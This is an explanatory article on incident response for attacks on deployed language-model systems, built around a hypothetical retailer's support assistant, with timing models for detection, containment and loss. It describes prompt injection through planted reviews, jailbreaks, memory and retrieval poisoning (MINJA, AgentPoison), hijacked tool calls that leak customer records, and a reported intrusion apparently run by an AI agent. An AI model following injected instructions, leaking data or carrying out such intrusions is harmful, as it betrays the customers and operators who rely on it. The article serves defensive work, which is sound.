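# Incident response for attacks on deployed AI systems: how detection and response times decide the damage

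## What incident response involves when the system is an AI model

Incident response is the organised work of detecting an attack on a computer system or a failure in it, containing the harm, removing the cause and restoring normal service. Security teams have done this for decades with ordinary software, and they now also have to do it with systems built around large language models, which are programs that take in and generate text. The text they generate increasingly consists of commands to other software. When an attack gets past such a system's safeguards, the loss depends on how fast harm accumulates and how long it takes to notice and stop it. Sometimes that delay causes nearly all of the loss. In other attacks the damage is complete before any alert could plausibly have gone off, and a faster response would have prevented very little of it.

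### The parts of a deployed system

A hypothetical online retailer runs a customer-support assistant with the usual parts. When a customer asks about a late parcel, the assistant finds the order, reads the returns policy, writes an answer and can issue a small refund.

The central component is the *model*, software that computes its output using billions of numbers, called weights, that were fixed during training. The *system prompt* is text that the retailer puts before every conversation, such as an instruction to discuss only the logged-in customer's orders. *Retrieved documents* are passages that a search step fetches from the policy pages or product reviews and adds to the model's input, a process called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Memory* holds notes from earlier conversations. *Tools* are functions that the model can call, such as looking up a customer record or issuing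 a refund, and *credentials* are the keys and tokens that give those calls access to the customer database. *Hosting* is the machines and networks that the system runs on. The retailer rents cloud servers for its own software and sends each conversation to the model supplier's servers.

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) surveys attacks on AI agents, which are models that choose and carry out actions through tools. It describes an agent as repeatedly planning a step, selecting a tool, executing it and updating the stored state. The weak point is the input, because the system prompt, the customer's question and the retrieved review all reach the model as text, and models do not reliably separate instructions from material they should only read. The model's output then turns into actions under the retailer's credentials, so Dehghantanha advises operators to treat that output as untrusted code and to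 assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

### The main attacks

*Prompt injection* is text in the model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type the text into the chat, or leave it in a product review that the assistant later retrieves while serving somebody else.

*Jailbreaking* tries to get around the restrictions that the model company trained into the model. For example, a user might use a fictional or "research only" framing to get the model to write material that it would normally refuse. The boundary between jailbreaking and prompt injection is blurry. Dehghantanha counts jailbreaks as a form of direct injection, while the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) lists the two separately. Separate entries are probably more useful to a responder, because fixing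 a jailbreak is usually the model company's job and fixing a planted review is usually the retailer's.

*Poisoning* means tampering with training data, stored memory or retrieved documents so that the model misbehaves later. CoSAI summarises a research attack called MINJA, in which an attacker with only ordinary chat access got a shopping assistant to store biased reasoning in its memory. The assistant later gave skewed recommendations to other shoppers.

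In *model extraction*, an attacker queries a model many times and uses the answers to build an imitation. This harms the model's owner, which in this example is not the retailer. *Stolen credentials* let an attacker bypass the model and query the customer database directly. CoSAI's example is an ordinary cloud breach from 2019, in which an intruder exploited a misconfigured firewall at the American bank Capital One, obtained temporary credentials, and took data on more than 106 million people. *Compromised dependencies* are software libraries or plug-ins that an attacker has added malicious code to and the retailer then installs. Libraries that haven't been tampered with can also be vulnerable. Dehghantanha cites a study that found 19 flaws allowing remote code execution across 11 frameworks for building agents.

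Real incidents tend to chain several of these. For example, an instruction hidden in a review reaches the model, the model calls the record-lookup tool, and the call succeeds because it uses valid credentials.

### The response lifecycle

Much of this work follows SP 800-61, a guide published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The 2012 edition presented incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) replaced the cycle in Revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*. They explain that it suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and narrow and a team could usually finish within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so waiting until the end to share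 lessons is too late.

Revision 3 replaces the phases with six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect are preparation, which an organisation does whether or not it is under attack. Detect, Respond and Recover are the response itself. An "improvement" category covers applying lessons from any function to all six as they arise. Nelson and colleagues also dropped the older edition's step-by-step instructions, arguing that such details change too often and vary too much between technologies for one static document. CoSAI supplies the AI-specific detail that this leaves out, function by function.

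| Function | General meaning | What CoSAI adds for AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set strategy, policy and authority | Decide who may put new model weights into production |
| Identify | Know the assets and the risks | Keep inventories of datasets, models, prompts and dependencies |
| Protect | Apply safeguards | Encrypt model files, limit access rights, filter inputs and outputs |
| Detect | Find and analyse possible attacks | Monitor prompts, outputs and tool use |
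| Respond | Act on a detected incident | Fall back to a safe earlier version, revoke leaked keys |
| Recover | Restore what the incident affected | Rebuild from trusted copies and test behaviour before relaunch |

The rest of the framework builds on this mapping. It contains a catalogue of incident types, a response plan with logging requirements and roles, six sample playbooks (each giving written steps for one kind of incident), and five case studies. It also describes five system designs, from a bare model to an agent that retrieves documents, and shows where each is open to attack. CoSAI's summary lists five phases, with containment on its own, but its detailed workflow combines containment with eradication and recovery. The five-phase version is better for timing a response because harm stops at containment. Eradication can then take weeks without adding to the loss, provided the containment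 holds.

The sample playbook for prompt injection starts with a software scan of user input, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known hostile templates. If the scan finds one, the playbook calls for suspending the user's session, re-screening the document or taking the agent offline, depending on where the template was found. The security team is alerted only after that, which is a sensible order where minutes count. But the steps have no time limits, and the playbook ends if the scan finds nothing, so it has no further step for catching an injection in unfamiliar wording.

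For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and specialists. These experts ranked the development of incident response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness among possible investments in AI security, but left it out of their ten most important areas. The rankings are the opinions of a small group, not evidence that playbooks reduce damage, and several of the paper's authors work for firms that sell AI security services.

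### One timeline, two intervals

Suppose that on a Monday morning the retailer's assistant starts disclosing other customers' records.

```
attack        first alert   decision      containment   cause         normal
starts        or report                   takes effect  removed       service
|-------------|-------------|-------------|-------------|-------------|
|<---- D ---->|<----------- R ----------->|
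09:00         09:50         10:15         10:20         Wednesday     Friday
```

*Detection time*, D, runs from the start of the attack to the first alert or report that reveals it, which here took 50 minutes. *Response time*, R, runs from that alert until containment takes effect. Here it was 30 minutes, with 25 spent working out what the alert meant and deciding what to do, and five spent carrying out the decision. Harm accumulates over D plus R, minus any delay the safeguards impose.

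D ends when an alert fires, even if nobody reads it. If the 09:50 alert had sat in a queue until 11:00, those 70 minutes would have counted toward R, and the remedy would have been staffing rather than better sensors. A report from outside also ends D. Capital One had logs of the intrusion, but according to CoSAI it learned of the breach when an outsider disclosed it.

Some sources use a single figure. Dehghantanha defines "time-to-contain" as containment time minus start time, which equals D plus R, or 80 minutes here. It is a fair measure of the total time, but it doesn't show whether detection or response was slow.

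The start is hard to determine. Dehghantanha points out that an injected instruction may lie in a document for hours or days before anything triggers it. With a planted review, the start could be the day the attacker posted it or the minute the assistant first acted on it, and no records leak in between. A figure for D in a poisoning case therefore means little without the starting point used to calculate it.

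### What differs from ordinary software

A hostile instruction is written in ordinary language. It can arrive through the same chat box as a complaint about a parcel, and the database query it triggers carries a valid key. CoSAI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems, V 1.0* (2025) concludes that responders cannot isolate an infected machine or block a malicious address when the threat works through natural language. That seems too strong, and the framework, published three months later, lists blocking users and addresses among its first measures. Blocking works against an attacker who types into the chat from one account, but not against a planted review, because the requests that trigger it come from innocent customers.

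The model's output also varies between runs of the same prompt. Microsoft's security blog contrasts this with conventional software, where the same input produces the same bad output and a fix proves that the fault is gone. That contrast is a little idealised, since conventional software has intermittent faults too. Still, an attack that works on one attempt in ten will fail three times in a row about 73% of the time, so an analyst who tries a suspicious prompt three times and sees nothing wrong has learned very little. Three clean runs after a repair are equally weak evidence that it worked. CoSAI asks operators to keep the raw outputs, since running the prompt again may not recreate them.

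Responders hope to trace a conventional software incident to a defective line of code, but the fault in the retailer's assistant may lie in the weights, a stored memory, one document out of thousands, or some combination that no one can isolate. CoSAI warns that poisoned training data can corrupt behaviour months after the tampering. Ordinary quality checks may also miss an attack. In AgentPoison, a research attack that CoSAI summarises, accuracy on normal queries fell by 1% or less. Microsoft accepts that an investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without finding a single defect. A plan that delays containment until the cause is diagnosed could therefore delay it indefinitely.

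Meanwhile, the assistant keeps answering customers. A Microsoft post describes thousands of harmful outputs occurring before a human reviewer sees the first, but it names no incident, so the figure is an illustration rather than a measurement. Attacks on other systems can also run at machine speed. The Capital One intruder, for example, copied about 30 gigabytes with the cloud service's own synchronisation command. The assistant's case is unusual because the retailer's own system does the damage, using the retailer's permissions, and may keep doing it after the attacker has logged off.

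Classification can fail too. Microsoft complains that the traditional categories of confidentiality, integrity and availability don't cover an assistant that generates dangerous instructions. The legal definition of an incident that Nelson and colleagues quote seems broad enough to cover this case, because it includes violations of security and acceptable-use policies. But the retailer would need to have written such a policy, and its ticketing software would need a specific category for these incidents.

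### What carries over

Many practices from conventional incident response still apply when the system is an AI model. Microsoft keeps the rule that one named person is in command, and that this person need not be the strongest technical expert. Stopping the harm still takes priority over explaining it, though the team investigates at the same time. Staff should be able to raise an alarm without fear of blame, because a late escalation may do much more harm than an unnecessary one. The team should tell the people affected what it knows, what it suspects and what it is doing about each.

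These are practitioners' judgements, and Microsoft offers no measurements for them. Still, the case for clear command looks stronger for AI than for ordinary software. If outputs vary and the cause may stay uncertain, alerts will seldom come with proof, so somebody needs the authority to act on suspicion. Escalating does little harm when it means waking a colleague, but switching off the assistant leaves every customer without support, which is needless harm if there was no attack (a *false stop*). CoSAI wants forensic copies made before containment, and any time spent copying counts towards R.

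### Who holds which lever

Two organisations can act on the retailer's assistant. The *provider* supplies the model, and the *deployer*, here the retailer, runs the product built on it. CoSAI, which calls deployers "consumers", makes providers responsible for the model's robustness, safety training, servers and standard guardrails. It makes deployers responsible for prompts and context, filtering within the application, compliance monitoring and incident detection. Dehghantanha makes much the same division, in which operators control the layer that connects the model to tools, documents and policy.

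The division of control between provider and deployer determines what each can do in an emergency. If the assistant is leaking customer records, the retailer can revoke the assistant's database credential, which stops it from fetching more records regardless of what the model generates. The provider cannot revoke the credential, but it can suspend the retailer's account, which ends every conversation at once. If a jailbreak works on the bare model, only the provider can retrain the model or withdraw that version. Until then, the retailer can at best try to block the jailbreak with filters. A deployer that runs a downloaded model on its own machines can replace or stop it at any time, but no provider monitors its traffic.

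The provider's monitoring can shorten the detection time, D. CoSAI makes the deployer responsible for incident detection, but Nelson and colleagues observe that a service provider may spot malicious activity sooner than any single customer, since it can correlate events across all of them. The provider's alert then ends D and starts the response time, R, before the retailer has been told. Nelson and colleagues want the contract to specify what information each party shares with whom, and whether the provider may act on the customer's behalf, for example by deactivating a service immediately. Reports from the customer to the provider can also be delayed. CoSAI warns that standard vendor support will not recognise inconsistent model output as a security incident, and recommends agreeing on escalation criteria and security contacts in advance. If a retailer starts looking for the right person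 at the provider only after the alert, the time it spends searching counts towards R.

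## Estimating how much time there is

In the running example, the retailer contained its leak 80 minutes after the attack began. Whether that was slow depends on how long the safeguards delayed the attacker and how much harm each further minute did. Winn Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, proposed a simple rule for comparing this delay with the response time.

### Schwartau's condition

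The rule comes from physical security, where banks judge a vault by how long its wall resists a cutting torch. Suppose the wall lasts 30 minutes. That is the protection time, P. If a sensor raises the alarm D minutes after the thieves light the torch, and guards arrive R minutes after the alarm, the guards get there D + R minutes into the attack. The thieves leave with nothing if the wall is still standing at that moment:

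```
P > D + R
```

If the wall fails first, the thieves have the vault to themselves until the guards arrive. That interval is the exposure time:

```
exposure = max(0, D + R − P)
```

If the alarm sounds after one minute and the guards arrive 12 minutes later, exposure is zero, with 17 minutes to spare. If the guards take 45 minutes, exposure is 16 minutes. The formula uses the maximum because an early arrival means no exposure, and the spare minutes can't reduce exposure on another night.

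Schwartau uses a jewellery shop as an example. A hammer breaks the plate-glass window at once, so P is zero, and sensors detect the break within a second. Calling the police, checking the call and dispatching a car take 20 seconds each, and the drive takes one to four minutes, so the police arrive two to five minutes after the alarm. Robbers plan for the low end and leave after two minutes, so D + R is 121 seconds. The owner can then estimate how much jewellery a thief could carry off in that time, and an insurer can put a price on that loss.

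For computer networks he also sets P to zero, because nobody knows how long a given safeguard will hold against a new attack. His example network detects an attack in 10 seconds. Notifying someone takes two minutes, getting them to where they can act takes five, and fixing the problem takes two, for a total exposure of 9 minutes and 10 seconds. He admits that five minutes is a generous figure for his audiences. He writes that notification alone can take up to 64 hours, the time from 5 pm on Friday to 9 am on Monday. His R also includes the repair, whereas R in the retailer's timeline stops at containment. His version therefore overstates the exposure when a fault is quick to block but slow to fix.

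Setting P to zero is cautious, but the condition P > D + R can then never hold, because detection and response always take some time. It also ignores the one kind of protection time that an operator can know exactly, which is a delay it built in on purpose. If the retailer holds every refund for 24 hours before paying it, P for refund fraud is 24 hours, and a team that cancels the pending refunds after 80 minutes loses nothing. The same system can have a different P for each kind of harm. The assistant displays a customer record as soon as it fetches one, so P for exposure of customer records is close to zero.

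Many safeguards on AI systems don't fit the vault picture well. An input filter either blocks a hostile prompt or lets it through, so it mostly changes the chance that an attack succeeds. It delays only an attacker who has to keep rewording the prompt, and nobody can say in advance how many attempts that will take.

### How the condition fares against data and adaptive attackers

Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security*, looked for real values of P, D and R in the VERIS Community Database, a public collection of 5,856 breach reports. Hacking or malicious software played a part in 1,795 of them. Only 150 of those gave an exact discovery time, and only five gave an exact exfiltration time, the time from the first compromise to the first theft of data, which the paper uses as a stand-in for P. The five values ranged from two days to two months. Four of the five reports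 also gave an exact discovery time, and in all four the theft came before the discovery. In one breach, for instance, the first theft came after two days and the victim discovered the breach after 15. Farhang and Grossklags conclude, very tentatively, that protection time tends to be shorter than discovery time.

The discovery times averaged 198 days, but that figure is probably too high as a guide to detection in general, because the calculation left out the fastest detections. It excluded reports that gave only a unit, such as "Seconds" or "Minutes", and the shortest time that remained was 10 hours. In the paper's list of 34 incidents with known containment times, 14 have a discovery time recorded only as seconds or minutes.

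The data on response times are no more reliable. Containment time in this database is supposed to be measured from the first compromise, so it should never be shorter than discovery time, but in many reports it is. Farhang and Grossklags suspect that the people filling in the form entered how long recovery took instead. An organisation that wants to know its own D and R will have to record its own timestamps, with a written rule for when each measurement starts.

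Attackers also respond to the defence. Schwartau's robbers allow themselves two minutes because they have estimated how quickly the police will arrive. If the police cut their response time to one minute, the robbers will presumably plan a one-minute raid and take the most valuable tray first, so halving the exposure time would cut the loss by less than half.

Farhang and Grossklags study this kind of contest as a game with no end date. An attacker strikes at regular intervals, a defender checks the system at regular intervals, and neither knows exactly when the other will move. Each wants to control the system for as much of the time as possible and pays a cost for every move. In their notation, *p* is how long an attack takes to succeed, *d* is how long a check takes to reveal the intrusion, and *r* is how long the repair takes. When the defender checks often enough to find and repair one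 intrusion before the next attack begins, the attacker controls the system for this fraction of the time:

```
(half the interval between checks + d + r) / interval between attacks
```

Suppose attacks come every 30 days, the defender checks daily, and *d* and *r* together take two days. The attacker then holds the system for an average of 2.5 days in every 30, or about 8% of the time. Cutting *d* and *r* to a total of one day lowers this to 5%, while checking twice as often lowers it only to 7.5%.

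Protection time has dropped out of the formula because Farhang and Grossklags assume that the defender cannot notice an attack in progress, an assumption they call pessimistic. The formula therefore does not justify spending nothing on safeguards when attacks can be noticed earlier. Under the assumption, a check made while the safeguards are still holding finds nothing. Once they fail, the average wait until the next check is half an interval, however long they held. In the bank, the alarm sounds while the wall is still standing, so each extra minute the wall lasts gives the guards another minute to travel. A safeguard gives responders time only if something raises an alarm before it fails. For the retailer's assistant, an alert on repeated blocked prompts would do this. If the filter instead fails silently on the twentieth attempt, the team has no more time to respond than if it had failed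 on the first.

The game also holds *p*, *d* and *r* constant and excludes attacks that the checks never reveal. The paper acknowledges both simplifications. Real values vary widely between incidents, and the effect of that variation is easy to underestimate.

### From exposure to loss

Exposure is a number of minutes, and some minutes do far more harm than others. Let *h(t)* be the damage rate at time *t*, such as records leaked per minute, and let *T* be the moment of containment, counted from the start of the attack. The loss is the damage rate added up over every moment until containment, plus *A(T)*, the harm that continues afterwards:

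```
L(T) = ∫ h(t) dt, from 0 to T, + A(T)
```

If safeguards delay the harm, *h* is zero until time P. The second term covers harm such as fraud that criminals commit with records they already have.

The share of the loss due to delay compares the actual containment time with T*, the fastest containment that was feasible:

```
share = (L(T) − L(T*)) / L(T)
```

The organisation should set T* before any incident. Afterwards, hindsight makes it easy to imagine an engineer who read and understood the alert immediately, and a team that wants to look good can claim that nobody could have acted sooner. T* should also correspond to a mechanism that exists or that the organisation could build.

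Suppose that the hijacked assistant leaks 600 records a minute, that P is zero, and that no harm occurs after containment. The alert comes at minute 10. Nobody acknowledges it for 25 minutes, the decision takes another 40, and carrying it out takes five. Containment therefore comes at minute 80, after the assistant has leaked 48,000 records. If an automatic cut-off had stopped the leak at minute 12, the total would have been 7,200. The slower response accounts for the other 40,800 records, or 85% of the leak.

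The earlier version of this incident also took 80 minutes, but detection took 50 of them. At a steady 600 records a minute, both versions lose the same number of records, but they need different remedies. In the new version, a better sensor that raised the alert at minute 5 would save 3,000 records, while halving the decision time would save 12,000.

With a steady leak, the damage rate cancels out, and the share of damage caused by delay is 1 − T*/T. The retailer could be wrong about the 600 by a factor of ten and still get 85%. Harm after containment, however, can change the share. Suppose that investigation and legal work cost as much as another 20,000 leaked records, regardless of when the leak stops. The total loss is then equivalent to 68,000 records, of which delay still caused 40,800, so the share falls to 60%. If instead the harm after containment is fraud, and every leaked record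 leads to the same amount of it, the share stays at 85%.

An automatic cut-off will also sometimes switch off a healthy assistant, and the cost of those false stops is not in L.

### Four damage patterns

Not every attack causes a steady leak. The cases in the table have the same starting rate of 600 records a minute and the same two containment times, and differ only in how the harm develops.

| How harm accumulates | Loss if contained at minute 12 | Loss if contained at minute 80 | Share due to delay |
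|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 7,200 | 48,000 | 85% |
| Finished after 2 minutes | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0% |
| Tails off, with a 5-minute time constant | about 2,730 | 3,000 | about 9% |
| Doubles every 10 minutes | about 11,200 | about 2.2 million | over 99% |

In a two-minute theft, the attacker takes one file or table and leaves. The alert arrives at minute 10, so even an instant response would save nothing. Only earlier detection, a safeguard that delays the copying, or limiting the data the assistant could access could have helped.

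The rate of harm falls when the attack loses opportunities. For example, a hostile review might start at the top of a "newest first" list, and newer reviews push it down until the assistant seldom retrieves it. A 5-minute time constant means the rate falls to about 37% of its previous value every five minutes. The loss up to time *T* is 600 × 5 × (1 − e^(−T/5)), which approaches 3,000. About 91% of that loss has happened by minute 12.

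Harm doubles only if it has a way to spread, such as a hijacked assistant that passes the hostile instruction on to other assistants, or stolen keys that unlock further keys. After T minutes, the loss is proportional to 2^(T/10) − 1, which is about 1.3 at minute 12 and 255 at minute 80. In the 80-minute case, roughly half of the loss falls in the last 10 minutes. Growth like this can't go on for long, because a retailer with 300,000 customers doesn't have 2.2 million records to lose. The figure in the table is therefore best read as a warning about the first hour.

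The number of records the retailer holds also limits the steady leak. If it held only 30,000, the assistant would have leaked them all by minute 50, and delay would account for 76% of the loss instead of 85%. If it held 7,000, they would all be gone before minute 12, and delay would account for none of the loss.

### When delay dominates

Delay causes most of the loss when more than half of the harm comes after T*. For a steady leak, this requires both the attack and the actual response to last more than twice T*. If T* is 12 minutes, the leak must continue past minute 24. For harm that doubles at a regular interval, responding one doubling time after T* is enough. For harm that tails off, delay can be the main cause only if T* is shorter than about 0.7 time constants, which is roughly three and a half minutes here, however slow the response is. Very few teams could promise to respond that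 quickly if a person has to read the alert first.

The calculation also holds only if containment stops the harm. If the retailer switches off the assistant but the attacker still has a stolen database key, harm continues at the same rate after T*, and the calculation includes savings that a fast response would not produce. A large fixed cost after containment lowers the share, as already described.

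Protection time raises the share of the loss that is due to delay. If safeguards hold back the steady leak for eight minutes, containment at minute 12 limits the loss to 2,400 records, compared with 43,200 at minute 80, so delay accounts for 94% of the larger loss. If they hold it back for 12 minutes, a response at T* prevents any loss, and delay accounts for all of it. Safeguards that delay the leak and a team that can respond within that time achieve more together than the sum of what each would achieve alone.

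The share only indicates where the avoidable part of the loss lies, not how large the loss is. A doubling attack that starts from one record a minute gives the same 99%, and 9% of a catastrophic loss may be larger than 99% of a minor one.

### Why averages mislead

Suppose that 95% of a company's responses take 10 minutes and the other 5% take 12 hours (720 minutes), with P at zero, so that these are also the exposure times. Expected exposure is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 720 = 9.5 + 36 = 45.5 minutes, more than four times the typical 10 minutes. The slow 5% contribute 36 of the 45.5 minutes, or 79%.

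The company's expected exposure is 45.5 minutes per incident, but no incident takes close to that long. Slow responses take 12 hours, while ordinary ones take 10 minutes, which is also the median, so a manager who watches only the median would see no problem. Halving the slow responses to six hours would cut expected exposure by 40%, compared with about 10% for halving the ordinary ones to five minutes.

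Schwartau's condition can also give the wrong answer when it is applied to averages. Suppose this company's safeguards hold for 60 minutes. Using the averages, P = 60 and D + R = 45.5, so the condition holds and exposure appears to be zero. But one incident in 20 has 11 hours of exposure, which makes the true average 33 minutes. Exposure has to be calculated for each incident and then averaged.

Slow responses contribute 79% of the expected harm if every minute of an attack does equal harm. If the attacker runs out of things to steal after two hours, slow responses contribute about 39%. If the theft finishes within two minutes, they contribute 5%, the same as their share of incidents. If the harm keeps doubling, they contribute practically all of it.

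Very slow responses often have an ordinary cause, such as a shift that nobody covers. Farhang and Grossklags open their paper with a hijacking in February 2014, when the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight diverted it to Geneva. Ground control knew immediately because he told them himself. The plane still landed without a Swiss escort, at 6:02 on a Monday morning, because the Swiss air force didn't operate before eight. The air force's average response time during office hours would not have reflected this gap. Schwartau's 64-hour weekend is an example of the same gap in a company's coverage.

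### Estimating the window from measured attacks

An organisation can usually estimate its own response time from drills and past incidents. Attackers' speed is harder to estimate, and the best figures come from companies that sell detection and response. Those companies see many intrusions, but not a random sample, and they profit when customers feel short of time.

CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) measures *breakout time*, the period between an intruder's first access and the move to a second system. The average for criminal intrusions fell from 98 minutes in 2021 to 84 in 2022, 62 in 2023, 48 in 2024 and 29 in 2025. The fastest case in 2025 took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike correctly describes the latest change as a 65% increase in speed, but the time available fell by about 40%, not 65%.

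A team that contains every intrusion in 28 minutes would beat the 29-minute average breakout time, but many attackers would still break out before they were contained. If a few slow intruders pull the average up, as is common with durations, more than half of breakouts take less than 29 minutes. The 27-second figure is also a poor basis for planning, because it describes a single intrusion and no human process can respond that fast. A low percentile, such as the time that nine in ten intrusions exceed, would be a better planning figure.

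Breakout is also only a step towards harm, and some attackers skip it. CrowdStrike gives the timeline of one intrusion at an American law firm, in which a caller persuaded an employee to grant remote access to a workstation. At 2 minutes 44 seconds the intruder ran a file-transfer program, and a firewall blocked the connection. Ten seconds later the intruder opened Google Drive, and data began moving there at 4 minutes 3 seconds. The firewall had delayed the theft by at most 79 seconds, a rare case in which an outsider can quantify P. This group steals only from the first machine and the shared folders it can reach, so a defender relying on the 29-minute breakout figure would have been watching for a move to other machines that never happened.

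The same timeline shows that there can be much less time to prevent damage entirely than to limit it. The firm had about four minutes to prevent any theft. But the attempt to copy files to Google Drive went on until almost 86 minutes after entry, and CrowdStrike says that its analysts detected the intrusion before the copying was complete. If the files moved at a steady rate, containment at minute 12 would have let through about a tenth of what the intruder sent over the whole period, so a response that came too late to stop the first files from leaving would still have prevented most of the harm.

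*AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion that the cloud-security company Sysdig recorded on 10 May 2026. The attacker entered through a known flaw in marimo, a notebook tool for writing and running code, then collected cloud credentials, used them to obtain a key to an intermediate server, and copied an internal database from there. Clark concludes that a language-model agent chose the later steps as it went along. He bases this on the form of the commands, a stray planning note among them, and a request for a table that the agent had apparently guessed was there.

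| Event in Sysdig's log | Time since entry |
|---|---|
| Search for credentials begins | 30 seconds |
| First use of a stolen cloud credential | 62 min 47 s |
| First login to the intermediate server | 66 min 46 s |
| Last recorded database query | 68 min 39 s |

Clark writes that the whole chain took under one hour, but the times in his log add up to almost 69 minutes. He also writes that four minutes passed between the collection of the credentials and their first use, but the log shows about 62 minutes. The log does show a four-minute gap between the first use of a credential and the login to the server, which may be where his figure comes from. The log is the better guide for estimating how much time there is.

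How much time the defender had depends on which event set off the alarm. An alert on the first login to the intermediate server would have left 113 seconds, while an alert on the earlier search for credentials would have left more than an hour. With the 70-minute response from the retailer's worked case, the earlier alert would have led to containment just under two minutes after the last query, too late to save anything. With the 30-minute response from the first version of the incident, containment would have come 32 minutes before the attacker first used a stolen credential. However, the defender would have had to cancel the credentials, because shutting down the notebook would not have stopped the attacker from using copies already taken.

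By Clark's account, 48 minutes passed between the end of the session on the notebook and the first use of a credential. No safeguard forced the attacker to wait, so the next attacker may not. Without that wait, the attack would have taken about 21 minutes, which is the safer number to plan with.

This is still only one case, and Clark does not say whether the target was a honeypot, a decoy machine that researchers set up to record intrusions. The Hacker News (2026) reports that earlier attackers had used the same flaw against honeypots. If this target was one, the attack was still that fast, but nobody was trying to stop it, and the database may have been much smaller than a working company's. *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* (Clark, 2026) describes a second intrusion through the same tool on 29 May, so the first was not a one-off.

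Neither set of timings transfers directly to the retailer's assistant, because in both the intruder had to get in and find something worth taking. The assistant already has access to the customer database, so if someone hijacks it, the first record may leak within seconds of the first hostile instruction. CrowdStrike counted more than 90 organisations where attackers in 2025 fed malicious prompts to legitimate AI tools to generate commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency. Breakout time is a poor measure for such attacks when the tool can already reach what the attacker wants.

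The retailer can measure the rest of its window itself. It can have a tester attack a copy of the assistant filled with invented customers, and note when the first record leaks, how many leak per minute, and whether anything caps the total. The retailer also has partial control over the damage rate. If the lookup tool refused to return more than 60 records a minute, the 80-minute leak would have exposed 4,800 records. Delay would still have caused 85% of the loss, but the total would have been smaller than the 7,200 that the automatic cut-off allowed at the original rate.

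## Detecting the attack

In the first version of the retailer's incident, 50 of the 80 minutes passed before any alert fired. An alert can only fire on something the system records, so detection time depends largely on what engineers chose to log long before the attack.

### What to record

CoSAI lists twelve attributes to log, from the text of the prompt to the response time. The table shows the ones that matter most to the retailer, plus writes to memory, which CoSAI does not list separately.

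| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Prompt, and the system prompt in force at the time | Injection typed into the chat, jailbreaks, a tampered system prompt |
| Output | Leaked customer data, harmful or manipulated answers |
| Model name and version | An unauthorised or swapped model |
| Retrieved documents | Planted instructions, a poisoned policy page |
| Tool calls with their arguments | A hijacked assistant that looks up records or pays refunds |
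| User or machine identity | Stolen credentials, accounts that act together |
| Number of tokens (word fragments) in and out | Model extraction, attempts to run up the bill |
| Writes to memory | Notes that an attacker has planted for later |

Few of these records are enough on their own to show an attack. A lookup of customer 8817's order is a leak if somebody else is logged in, so the retailer has to compare the tool call with the user's identity. CoSAI's list also includes a session identifier on every record, which makes that comparison possible. An investigator can also use the identifier to trace a strange answer back to the review that the search step retrieved, and forward to any refunds the assistant then paid.

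The database's own logs should include the same identifier. The *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) from Japan's AI Safety Institute notes that organisations often detect an AI incident as an ordinary security incident and trace it to the AI system only in later analysis. At the retailer, a database administrator might be the first to notice the attack, because a valid account is running far more queries than usual. Without the identifier, the administrator could see that the queries used the assistant's credential but not which conversation prompted them. The guide warns that organisations that can control an AI system but not observe it tend to overreact. Without a way to find the conversation, the administrator could only cut off the assistant's database access for every customer.

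### Privacy and storage

Text takes up little space. If a session fills 20 kilobytes, a service with a million sessions a day writes 20 gigabytes a day, or about 7 terabytes a year, which a company of that size can easily afford to store. Saving a full copy of the retrieved documents in every session takes more space. The log can record a version number instead, as long as somebody keeps the old versions. If nobody does, an attacker could edit the planted review after the attack and remove the evidence. CoSAI accepts that real systems have limited resources and recommends setting retention goals during design.

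Protecting privacy is harder, because customers type addresses, medical complaints and sometimes card numbers into a chat box. If the assistant leaks 48,000 records, a complete log of its outputs contains a second copy of all of them, and an intruder who gains access to the log can read them without prompt injection. CoSAI asks for privacy controls on prompt logs but doesn't specify them. The obvious ones are masking card numbers and names before logging them, and limiting who can read the rest. Masking should leave an internal customer number in place, because responders will need to know whose data leaked.

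Deleting logs early protects customers' privacy but also helps attackers who work slowly. Suppose an attacker plants a note in the assistant's memory in March and it takes effect in September. With 30 days of logs, responders would see the effect but not which account planted the note or what else that account had planted. One compromise is to delete conversations after 30 days but keep identities, document versions, tool calls and memory writes for a year or more. These records are still personal data, but they generally reveal less about a customer than the conversations do.

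### The earliest signal of each attack

Dehghantanha classifies attacks by where they persist, such as a session, a search index, a stored memory or a software update channel, but doesn't measure how long they go unnoticed. The delays in this table are rough estimates based on how each attack works.

| Attack | Earliest visible signal | Who sees it | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection typed into the chat | Known hostile wording, or a run of blocked attempts | Deployer's input filter | Seconds, or much longer if the wording is new |
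| Jailbreak | Harmful text in an answer | Provider's or deployer's output filter | Seconds, or days if only a user notices |
| Hijacked tool call | A call that doesn't match the session's customer | Deployer's tool log | Seconds |
| Planted document | The same document behind several odd answers | Deployer, or puzzled customers | Hours to weeks |
| Poisoned memory | A new note that contains an instruction | Deployer, if it logs memory writes | Days to months |
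| Poisoned training data | Strange behaviour on particular inputs | Provider's testers or outside researchers | Months |
| Model extraction | Similar prompts from many accounts | Provider | Days to months |
| Stolen credentials | Database queries that match no session | Database or cloud team | Minutes to months |
| Compromised dependency | An unexpected network connection, or a public warning | Hosting team, or the library's maintainers | Hours to months |

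A hijacked tool call is the easiest of these to catch because it is a single event with exact arguments. A simple rule can compare the customer number in the call with that of the logged-in customer, and the first wrong lookup sets off the alert however the attacker worded the injection. In the retailer's leak, such a rule would have cut D from 50 minutes to a few seconds, and it could have blocked the lookup instead of just reporting it. It wouldn't catch a harmful call on the customer's own account, such as an undeserved refund for one of their orders.

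A poisoned memory is much harder for the retailer to detect. The attacker's note looks like any other note when the assistant saves it, and it does nothing until somebody asks a relevant question. The retailer may notice quickly if the note then causes something dramatic, but if it only skews product recommendations, as in the MINJA attack, every answer looks plausible and the manipulation could go on for months.

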